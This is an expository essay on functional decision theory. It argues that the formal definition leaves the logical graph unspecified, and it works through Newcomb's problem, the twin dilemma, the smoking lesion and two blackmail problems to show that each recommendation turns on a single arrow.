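# The unspecified logical graph in the formal definition of functional decision theory

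## Background: choosing when the choice has been predicted

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes it as a replacement for causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which have divided philosophers for decades. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its reasoning carries out, not merely moving its own body. To do this, the agent must know what else in the world would differ if the function had a different output. The formal definition of FDT takes that knowledge as an input and gives no rule for obtaining it.

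Under all three theories, an agent considers each option in turn. It constructs a scenario in which it takes that option, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a hypothetical, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability in that scenario, and adds up the results. The option with the highest total wins. The theories differ in how the agent should construct the hypothetical, specifically in which parts of its picture of the world it should change when it imagines acting differently. In most everyday decisions, the three methods give the same answer. They give different answers when something in the world matches the agent's choice without being an effect of it, and the standard way to arrange this is to have somebody predict the choice in advance.

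### Newcomb's problem and the twins

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Her past predictions of this kind have been right 99% of the time. By the time the agent chooses, the contents of box B are already fixed and the predictor has left.

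Evidential decision theorists take only box B. They think an agent should judge an option by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that option. If the agent learns that it took only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so its expected payoff is $990,000. If it learns that it took both boxes, it has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, so its expected payoff is $11,000.

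Causal decision theorists take both boxes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, stated their rule as choosing acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts are a sign of bad outcomes they do not cause. The agent can no longer change the contents of box B, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty. But a good predictor will foresee this reasoning, so people who follow it typically get only $1,000. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, compared the situation they describe to being offered a million dollars to believe that the sky is green, where one might well want the money even though the offer is no evidence about the sky.

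A second case has no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The twins cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as Newcomb's. With these figures, the agent's payoffs are identical in the two cases.

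| The agent's choice | Box B is full, or the twin cooperates | Box B is empty, or the twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone, or cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes, or defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin defects too, so each gets $1,000. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin had also cooperated, which would be much better for her.

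### Seeing and doing

The case against EDT is based on the difference between observing something and causing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized this difference mathematically, and FDT also relies on his formalism.

Pearl's method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly causes the second. For example, air pressure affects both the reading on a barometer and whether a storm comes, so the graph has an arrow from pressure to each of them and no arrow between the reading and the storm. Someone who sees the needle drop should expect a storm, since a low reading is evidence of low pressure, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. Pearl represents pushing the needle with a do operator, written do(reading = low), which erases every arrow that points into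 the reading, fixes its value at "low", and recomputes only the variables downstream of it. The reading has no variables downstream, so the probability of a storm doesn't change.

*Causal Models*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), describes a case with the same structure, but with a decision to make. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days and cannot detect it. The deficiency tends to make her eat bananas and tends to give her migraines, but the bananas themselves are harmless. When she has the deficiency, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of a migraine; otherwise, each chance is 10%. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20. She has to decide whether to eat a banana on the way to work.

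If she treats eating as something she observes, then a banana is bad news. The probability of a migraine is about 65% given that she eats and about 12% given that she does not, so the expected values are roughly −12 and −2.4, and EDT in its simplest form tells her to abstain. If she treats eating as an intervention, she deletes the arrow from the deficiency to the banana. In the mathematics, the joint probability of the three variables is a product,

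P(deficiency) × P(banana | deficiency) × P(migraine | deficiency),

and the intervention strikes out the middle factor and puts a fixed value in its place. The probability of a migraine is now 26% whichever she does. Eating comes to −4.2 and abstaining to −5.2, so under CDT she eats the banana and is one unit better off. Most people find this the sensible answer. Defenders of EDT have replies, one of which is that a person who knows she is deliberating should not expect the old correlation to hold for her, but the simple version of the theory does go wrong here.

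Cheryl could not have worked out from probabilities alone which arrow to delete. Yudkowsky gave the example of rain and wet pavements, which would be correlated whether rain wetted pavements, wet pavements caused rain, or some third thing caused both. To distinguish these hypotheses, one can pour water on the pavement and see whether it rains. A causal graph therefore contains information that the correlations do not, and experiments can supply it.

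To a causal decision theorist, Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the case of Cheryl's banana. The agent's character at the time of the prediction causes both the prediction and the act. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow leading into it and leaves the contents of box B unchanged. In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain what about the predictor makes them give up the $1,000 if they would not give up the banana (his own examples were different, but of the same kind).

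### Two calculators

FDT is an answer to that challenge, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anybody who sees 7336 on one screen can be nearly certain that the other shows the same number, even though the machines may differ in design and no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that one might attribute the agreement to shared history, since any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events. But they point out that calculators on different sides of the universe, built by species that had discovered arithmetic independently, would agree just as well.

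Yudkowsky's 2010 paper contains a tighter version of the argument. An inspector examines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, transistor by transistor, and confirms that each is about to multiply 678 by 987. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each an even chance. If only physical causes connected the machines, then, since she knows their starting states completely, seeing one screen would give her no information about the other. She would have to treat the screens like two separate coin tosses, with a 25% chance that both show 669,186 and a 50% chance that they disagree. But she should expect them to agree. A graph that represents her expectations correctly therefore needs another node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. Yudkowsky adds that using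 such a node to get the predictions right does not require believing that numbers exist in a Platonic realm.

Yudkowsky and Soares named the relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function, meaning that both would have behaved differently if the function's output had been different. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) describes the systems as having identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would write something else if the calculator displayed something else. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris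 had been green.

An agent's reasoning also computes a decision function, which takes in beliefs, goals and observations and yields an action. The twin computes the same function in the next room. Newcomb's predictor need not run it exactly, but she has an accurate model of it, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a kind of twin inside her head. The predictor's occasional mistakes weaken the dependence but don't remove it. An agent who follows FDT evaluates an option by imagining that her decision function yields it, changing everything that subjunctively depends on the function, and holding the rest fixed. When she imagines defecting, she imagines her twin defecting too, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. For the same reason, she leaves box A behind in Newcomb's problem. Cheryl's potassium deficiency, by contrast, does not compute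 or model her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a parallel case, in which a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and conclude that the agent should smoke, and the same reasoning implies that Cheryl can eat her banana.

### An impossible supposition

The step "imagine that her decision function yields it" requires the agent to imagine something logically impossible. When a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if he took both boxes, he is asking about something that could happen, since he is physically able to take one box or both. But if a given decision function yields "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. There is no possible world in which the same function yields "defect" on that input, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 equals anything but 7336. At least one of the two outputs the agent compares is therefore impossible, although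 she cannot tell which until she has finished deliberating.

Philosophers call a conditional of this sort, whose "if" part could not be true, a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for intelligent agents embedded in their environments needs counterpossibles. Under the usual theory of counterfactuals, a conditional is true if its "then" part holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its "if" part holds. If there are no such worlds because the "if" part is impossible, the conditional is true by default, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes. "If my function yielded 'two boxes', box B would be empty" and "if my function yielded 'two boxes', box B would be full" are then both true, so an agent cannot use such conditionals to choose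 between options.

The difficulty is older than FDT, which descends from two earlier proposals. Wei Dai posted the first, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2009. It developed into updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent adopts the policy, or plan from observations to actions, that is best by the beliefs it held before observing anything. Dai asked what the consequences would be if a program returned one output instead of another. Where simply tracing the program's calls did not give the answer, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would form beliefs about the consequences, and listed uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. The second proposal, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010, added nodes for computations to Pearl's graphs and represented the agent's decision as the output of one of those computations.

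The formal definition of FDT uses a logical graph, whose arrows run from the outputs of functions as well as from physical causes. The arrows for the two calculators seem easy to draw, since both screens would presumably show 7337 if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. It is less clear whether a third machine, adding the same numbers in the opposite order, would also show 7337, or whether a fourth, adding 6288 and 1049, would show 7338. No experiment can test this, because no one can change a sum and observe what follows. The same uncertainty applies to a decision function and everyone who imitates it, predicts it or merely resembles it. This leaves open who or what determines which things would change along with the function's output.

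## The formal definition and the input it leaves blank

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their formal definition by writing out the rule that EDT, CDT and FDT share. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) × U(oⱼ).  (1)

Here o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on are the possible outcomes, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and U(oⱼ) measures how much she values oⱼ. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of oⱼ in the hypothetical where she takes action a after observing x.

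The theories disagree only about the hooked arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares rely here on Joyce's 1999 theorem that any agent whose preferences and judgements of likelihood satisfy his axioms will want to maximize a quantity of this form. The theorem leaves open what the agent should think would happen if she took each action, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT, CDT and FDT as three ways of settling that.

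The agent makes each hypothetical by altering her model of the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the altered model to notes on scratch paper. The agent uses it to score an action and need not believe it or think it describes another possible world. A decision theory has to specify what the model must contain and how the agent should alter it.

Under EDT, the model is a probability distribution P, and the agent alters it by conditioning on an action. She discards every possibility in which she does not take the action, then rescales the probabilities of the rest. Causal and functional decision theorists both object to conditioning. Suppose a rational agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she learned that she had picked up the $1, she would infer that she'd had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But picking up the $1 would just leave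 her $99 worse off.

### The causal equation

CDT replaces conditioning on the action with Pearl's do operator:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x).  (3)

ACT is the variable for the agent's physical action, OBS is the variable for her observations, and V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | …) is the probability-weighted average of V under whatever follows the vertical bar, and argmaxₐ is the action that makes this average highest. The agent still conditions on her observations but intervenes on her action.

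The new input is G, the causal graph, which determines which correlations in P remain when the do operator sets ACT. The same P is compatible with many graphs, so equation (3) gives no recommendation until someone specifies G. Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss how to construct G and refer the reader to Pearl.

### From the true operator to the logical graph

In FDT, P must also contain variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One variable might represent the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336 and a little on other numbers in case the agent has miscalculated. Another represents the output of the agent's own decision function. To evaluate an action, she supposes that this variable equals that action.

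Yudkowsky and Soares first write down the equation they would have liked to use:

FDT\*(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | true(FDT(P̲, x̲) = a)).

The true operator takes a logical sentence and updates P to reflect a scenario in which the sentence holds. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent could use the operator to find her probability that the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, would hold if there were only finitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. A definition of the operator would have to cover every such case, so it would have to specify how the truth or falsity of any mathematical statement bears on everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "it's not clear how to define" the operator.

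According to a footnote in the paper, some functional decision theorists hope to condition on logical sentences as one conditions on ordinary evidence. This would give an evidential version of FDT that needs no graph. But conditioning on a sentence means dividing by its probability, and an agent who knows that a mathematical sentence is false gives it probability 0. No accepted definition of conditional probability works for false logical sentences.

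They therefore borrow from CDT. A causal decision theorist needs to be told the causal structure of the world, so a functional decision theorist can ask to be told its logical and mathematical structure as well. If a graph G shows how changing a logical variable affects all the other variables, Pearl's do operator can take the place of the true operator:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a)).  (4)

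This is the official definition. P, x, V, E and argmaxₐ mean what they meant in equation (3), except that P now covers mathematical variables too. FDT replaces the undefined `true` operator in FDT\* with a well-understood one and adds a third input, the logical graph G. Given P, G and x, the rest is calculation. But G now has to contain what `true` would have determined, namely what else would differ if the function had a different output.

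### A variable that names itself

Yudkowsky and Soares call the underlining in equation (4) dequoting. Inside a name, an underlined symbol stands for its current value, so if x is 3, then Zx̲ is the name Z3. FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) therefore names a single variable in the agent's model, which represents the output of FDT when it runs on exactly her beliefs, graph and observations. Without the underlining, FDT(P, G, x) is the action that the calculation produces.

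The agent can compute her function's output without already knowing it, so this is not circular, though it looks that way. She only needs a variable for the output, just as one can write "let n be 6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. The do operator then sets the variable to each available action in turn, so it doesn't matter what value she expected it to have.

The variable is part of P, and its name contains P, so P must contain a complete description of itself. A finite object can contain such a description, although the description would seem to need another one inside it, and so on forever. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, proved in 1938, shows how to construct such objects. Programmers call the technique quining, and a simple example is a program that prints its own text. The program consists of instructions and a stored copy of those instructions. The instructions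 print the stored copy twice, once as instructions and once as stored text, so the printout is the whole program even though the stored copy is only part of it.

The self-reference is therefore harmless. But quining only ensures that the agent has a variable for her own output. It gives her no information about which other variables should change when that one does.

### Two changes from causal decision theory

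A CDT agent intervenes on ACT, the variable for what her body does, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Levinstein and Soares, whose definition has the same form, summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." Intervening on the output changes ACT, which is downstream of it, and anything else that G places downstream.

The other change is that Equation (4) does not condition on the observation OBS = x. The observation appears only in the name of the variable the agent intervenes on. When the observation is y instead of x, a CDT agent conditions on OBS = y, while an FDT agent intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲).

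Suppose that both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the agent can see that box B is full. A CDT agent rules out every scenario in which it is empty. An FDT agent considers what would follow if her function yielded "take both" on the input "box B is full", and she gives weight to scenarios in which the predictor foresaw this and left the box empty. (In working through this case, Yudkowsky and Soares write a formula that does condition on the observation, which causes trouble of its own.)

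MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli showed in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) that these two changes can be made separately. They add a node for the agent's decision rule, meaning her whole plan from observations to actions, and define FDT as intervening on that node without conditioning on any observations. This simplifies the published theory, in which the agent chooses only the output for her current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the version in which she chooses a whole plan, but think the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

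An agent could also intervene on her decision rule and ignore her observations while using an ordinary causal graph. MacDermott and colleagues call this updateless CDT. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not box B is transparent, because in their model the agent's rule physically influences the prediction. But it recommends defecting against a twin, because changing one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's. FDT recommends cooperating because its graph has an arrow from one twin's rule to the other's that doesn't represent a physical process. So an agent can adopt FDT's treatment of observations without specifying a logical graph. She needs the logical graph to work out what else would change with her function's output when no physical influence connects them.

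### What somebody has to supply

Drawing the logical graph requires knowing which things in the world are outputs of the function and which arrows lead from those outputs to other things. For the calculators, this means deciding whether adding the same numbers in the opposite order counts as the same function, and whether an arrow leads from that function's output to a different sum, so that the sum would change as well.

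Soares and Fallenstein had already described the difficulty of identifying outputs in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), while discussing a graphical version of UDT that anticipated equation (4). A sufficiently detailed model of the world contains molecules, not algorithms. Even for CDT, someone has to group many transistors or neurons into a single node for the agent's action, and Soares and Fallenstein considered CDT underspecified for that reason. A logical graph also requires a way to tell which physical processes carry out which algorithms. They asked how an agent would recognize its own algorithm in an opponent whose program was in another programming language, or whose programmer had disguised it.

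This is a problem even for near-perfect twins because of how equation (4) names variables. The agent's variable is the output of FDT on her exact beliefs, graph and observations. If her twin has noticed a crack in the wall of the other room, the twin has a different x, so strictly speaking the twin's choice is the value of a different variable. Levinstein and Soares avoid this by stipulating that the twins have the same state of knowledge. For any less perfect pair, somebody must decide which differences to ignore.

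Finding all the copies of the agent's algorithm would still not be enough to draw the arrows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. His action should presumably depend on her algorithm and on some source of randomness, but a search for copies would miss the arrow from her algorithm because he is not a copy. Knowing what to draw is even harder when another algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it, or when other people act on a rough model of her. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a satisfactory account would have to cover the connection between the agent's algorithm and all other algorithms. Levinstein and Soares also acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and a theory of conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible, but they think the dependencies are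 clear enough in the cases they discuss.

Yudkowsky and Soares require that the agent's hypotheticals for two actions differ in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on her function. A graph for Newcomb's problem with no arrow from her function to the prediction would violate the "all", and a graph with an arrow from her function to a lesion she was born with would violate the "only". But applying this test requires already knowing what subjunctively depends on the function, which is the information the graph was meant to provide. They set aside the question of how the agent meets the condition, partly because people seem to reason about predictions of their own behaviour fairly well.

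It is also unclear whether G should describe the world or the agent's views. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a graph that accurately describes how changing a logical variable affects other variables. Levinstein and Soares describe the graph as encoding the agent's views on subjunctive dependence. An agent can have such views, and equation (4) will turn them into a recommendation. But if the graph has to be accurate, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, the definition needs a standard for telling accurate graphs from inaccurate ones, and it doesn't include one.

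### No counterpart to Pearl's method

Causal decision theorists also need a graph, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that equation (4) has "shakier philosophical foundations" than equation (3). Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence.

MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would, in principle, give a causal decision theorist the data she needs. She finds agents similar to herself who face the same problem, randomly assigns each an action, and records what they observe and how well they do. She must assign the actions from outside the system so that a predictor could not have foreseen them.

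A trial like this would not help a functional decision theorist. If an agent cooperates because the experimenter's coin landed heads, she is not acting on the output of her decision function, so her twin's behaviour is not evidence of what would happen if the function itself output "cooperate". To find that out, the experimenter would have to change the function's output everywhere at once, which is impossible. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem" because nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could learn what she needs to know to apply the theory.

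Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt whether Pearl's framework can represent these dependencies satisfactorily. They do not give a reason, but one likely difficulty is the direction of the arrows. In a causal graph, an arrow runs from air pressure to a barometer's needle because the pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. But mathematical facts often imply each other. If 6288 + 1048 is 7336, then 7336 − 1048 is 6288, and vice versa, so arithmetic gives no reason to draw the arrow in one direction rather than the other. Yet the result of the do operator depends on which way the arrow points.

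*Functional Decision Theory* calls working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". A footnote leaves detailed discussion of the problem to other work and points to the literature on counterpossibles and on uncertainty about logical facts. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, complained in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the details of the theory were missing because it gave no account of how to compute probabilities under an impossible supposition.

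The problem remains if FDT is stated without graphs. Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose graphs for being simple, formal and easy to visualize, and that some functional decision theorists do not fully endorse their equations. Their arguments rely only on the independence relations between variables in the graphs, so any formalization that preserves those relations should give the same recommendations. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek states FDT without a graph, using the probability that each state of the world would obtain if the agent's decision algorithm favoured a given action. The agent then needs those probabilities instead of the arrows, and Kocurek notes that there is no method for discovering such dependencies comparable to the methods for discovering causal structure.

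## The authors' own graphs and what one arrow decides

Yudkowsky and Soares try out equation (4) on a series of problems faced by three imagined agents. Eve follows EDT, Carl follows CDT, and Fiona follows FDT. For each problem, they write an agent's beliefs as a probability distribution P and, for Carl and Fiona, a graph G, then calculate what the agent does. They stipulate that the beliefs are accurate. The graphs have only a handful of nodes, so a reader can easily redo the calculations, or change an arrow and see whether the answer changes.

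### Newcomb's problem

In Carl's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from his predisposition to his act and to the prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and the act and the box together determine the payoff. Fiona's graph has the same shape, but the output of her decision function replaces the predisposition, and she intervenes on that output instead of on her act. A separate node represents whether the predictor is right, which happens with probability 0.99.

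Suppose Fiona sets her function's output to "one box". Her act changes to match, and so does the prediction, so box B is full with probability 0.99. If she sets the output to "two boxes", the box is full with probability 0.01. Her expected payoffs are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box. Eve gets the same two figures by conditioning on her act. (The paper gives her first figure as $999,000, which is a misprint.)

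Now delete the arrow from Fiona's function to the prediction and leave everything else alone. She still has some probability r that the box is full, but r no longer varies with the output she is considering:

one box: r × $1,000,000

two boxes: r × $1,001,000 + (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever r is. This is Carl's calculation, although Fiona is still following equation (4) and intervening on her decision function. A good predictor would foresee that she will two-box, so she would usually find the box empty and average $11,000 instead of $990,000.

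Even a very weak dependence can change her choice. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing yields a × $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so Fiona takes one box whenever a is above 0.5005. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, by the statistician Neal (2026), gives the same threshold for EDT and CDT to disagree.

Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that a causal diagram is only a heuristic device until somebody specifies the function each arrow stands for. If Fiona's predictor were wrong 99% of the time, the graph would have the same arrows, but one-boxing would yield $10,000 on average and two-boxing $991,000. Yudkowsky and Soares do specify these functions, as part of P.

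A causal decision theorist will object that the arrow doesn't belong in the graph, because two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing: it is better whether the box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that anyone who compares the options this way has already assumed there is no arrow. They think that varying the choice while holding the prediction fixed is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. One could equally hold fixed that the prediction nearly always matches the choice, and then switching to two boxes makes the agent worse off. They conclude that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is correct. That seems right, but it also means that dominance is no argument for drawing the arrow.

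Fiona's confidence that box B is full doesn't lead her to take both boxes either. She can work out in advance that she will take one box, so she is about 99% sure that box B is full. But when she considers two-boxing, she recalculates the contents of the box from the altered output and gets a 1% chance that it is full.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, an arterial lesion makes those who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

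Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper with observing in 1978 that renaming the variables turns Newcomb's problem into this one.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| The agent is disposed to take both boxes | The agent has the lesion |
| The predictor predicts two boxes | The agent gets cancer |
| Box B is empty | The agent dies |
| The agent takes both boxes | The agent smokes |
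| The prediction matches the disposition 99% of the time | The cancer matches the lesion 99% of the time |

Eve's model needs no other change, so her calculations stay the same. She refrains because refraining has an expected value of $990,000 and smoking has one of $11,000. Carl's graph also stays the same, except that the lesion replaces his predisposition. He smokes because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whatever his chance of cancer.

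If Fiona's graph carried over in the same way, it would have an arrow from her decision function to the cancer. She would then prefer not smoking by $979,000, the same margin by which she prefers taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But Yudkowsky and Soares redraw her graph without the arrow, because a lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not model her decision.

Eve's P and Carl's graph are the same in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, apart from the names, so neither the probabilities nor the causal structure distinguishes the two. Fiona takes one box and smokes only because Yudkowsky and Soares have judged that a lesion is not a predictor. Almost everyone will agree with that judgement, but they make it before they apply the equation.

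The judgement has some independent support. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky imagines offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments. One, offered before the predictor makes her prediction, is to take one box. The other, offered before the cancer spreads, is not to smoke. The theorist would accept the first, because it would make the predictor more likely to fill the box, and reject the second, because it would do nothing for her health. So even Carl can recognize a difference between the problems. However, this test depends on the commitment physically influencing the prediction. It gives no reason to draw an arrow between twins in separate rooms, where binding one has no effect on the other, and FDT needs an arrow there too.

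### Two decision functions

Yudkowsky and Soares can't redraw Fiona's graph just by leaving out an arrow, because the lesion affects what Fiona wants, and her goals are part of the input to her decision function. They therefore give her two possible sets of goals. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her if she has the lesion and costs her $1 if she doesn't. This leads to two distributions, P_S for the smoking-lover and P_R for the other, and so to two decision-function nodes, FDT(P̲_S, G̲) and FDT(P̲_R, G̲). Both nodes have arrows to her act, and the lesion determines which one controls it, but Fiona doesn't know which one she is running.

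Take the case in which she does have the lesion, so that she intervenes on FDT(P̲_S, G̲). Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and q her probability that the other function would output "smoke". Her chance of survival is worth $10,000 if she has the lesion and $990,000 if she doesn't. Her expected utilities are

smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

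Smoking is better by p × $1,000. For example, if she gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, the advantage is $200. The advantage is smaller than Carl's $1,000 because the output she sets controls her body only if she has the lesion.

In these sums, q is the same whichever output Fiona considers, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two outputs as independent. This is another choice, and not an obvious one, because the two functions are the same procedure applied to inputs that differ only in how much the agent values smoking. One could argue that if one output were different, the other would be too.

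Suppose, then, that somebody ties the two nodes together, so that both functions always give the same output. If Fiona's output is "smoke", she now smokes with or without the lesion:

smoke: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $991,000

refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

The advantage of smoking becomes $1,000, whatever p is, and she still smokes. A looser link, in which one output only makes the same output from the other function more likely, gives an advantage between p × $1,000 and $1,000.

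The fully tied graph is mistaken. An agent without the lesion loses $1 by smoking, so her function would output "refrain" even if she used the tied graph, and the two outputs would differ. But this mistake changes only the size of the advantage, so FDT's recommendation is the same whether or not the graph links the two functions to each other. The recommendation can reverse, however, if the graph links either function strongly enough to the cancer.

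Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher Ellery Eells that the smoking lesion problem is contrived, because the agent has to decide without knowing her own desires. They add that it is unfair to Eve. If she lived among people who followed EDT, none of them would smoke, and the correlation that worries her would not exist. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

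Neal describes a version that avoids the uncertainty about desires. Everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but correlated with cancer. The lesion tends to make people use a decision rule that tells them to smoke. This is closer to Newcomb's problem, because an agent's choice is now evidence about her way of deciding. Neal thinks FDT should still recommend smoking, because the agent's output does not change the lesion and it doesn't matter to her what other people with the same decision function do. This is again a judgement about which arrows to draw, though an easy one. Neal is less sure what FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem if the predictor only sorts people into statistical categories.

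### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona's graph again has two function nodes, this time for her output on seeing box B full and her output on seeing it empty. An arrow runs from the "full" output to the prediction. The prediction determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two outputs controls her act.

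Suppose Fiona sees that box B is full. She intervenes on the "full" output. Let q now stand for her probability of taking both boxes if she saw box B empty. If she sets the "full" output to "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresees this and she gets $1,000,000. Otherwise she finds box B empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. If she sets the output to "two boxes", there is a 99% chance that she finds box B empty, and a 1% chance that the predictor fills it by mistake and she gets $1,001,000. The totals are

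one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

The paper misprints $10,010 as "$110,00". Someone who finds box B empty should take the $1,000, so q should be 1, which gives $990,010 for leaving box A behind and $11,000 for taking both boxes. But Fiona leaves box A behind for any value of q. As equation (4) requires, the sums do not condition on what she sees.

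The arrow to the prediction is again essential. Without it, the chance r that the box is full stays the same whatever she considers doing, and two-boxing is better by r × $1,000. The relation between her two outputs matters much less. If they were linked so that Fiona did the same thing whatever she saw, one-boxing would yield an expected $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she would still take one box.

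### Two kinds of blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares take two further problems from Soares and Fallenstein. In XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. In Fiona's graph, the letter depends on the termites and, through the prediction, on her function, but no arrow runs from her function to the termites. If the chance of termites is t, paying costs her t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, while refusing costs t × $1,000,000, so she refuses. Carl also refuses. Eve pays, because once the letter has arrived, learning that she had paid would prove that the house had no termites. Fiona would pay too if her graph had an arrow from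 her function to the termites that reproduced this correlation.

In mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about herself and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Fiona's graph has an arrow from her output on receiving the threat to the blackmailer's decision. If the blackmailer never errs, paying costs Fiona $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses, even after receiving the threat. If there is a small chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay, refusing costs that chance times $1,000,000 on average, and she refuses as long as the chance is below 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100, so she pays. (The paper has 0.011% here, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.) Without the arrow, her choice of output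 would not affect her chance of receiving the threat, and she would pay, as Eve and Carl do.

In all five problems, then, one can reverse Fiona's choice by adding or removing a single arrow from her decision function.

| Problem | Published graph | Graph with one arrow changed |
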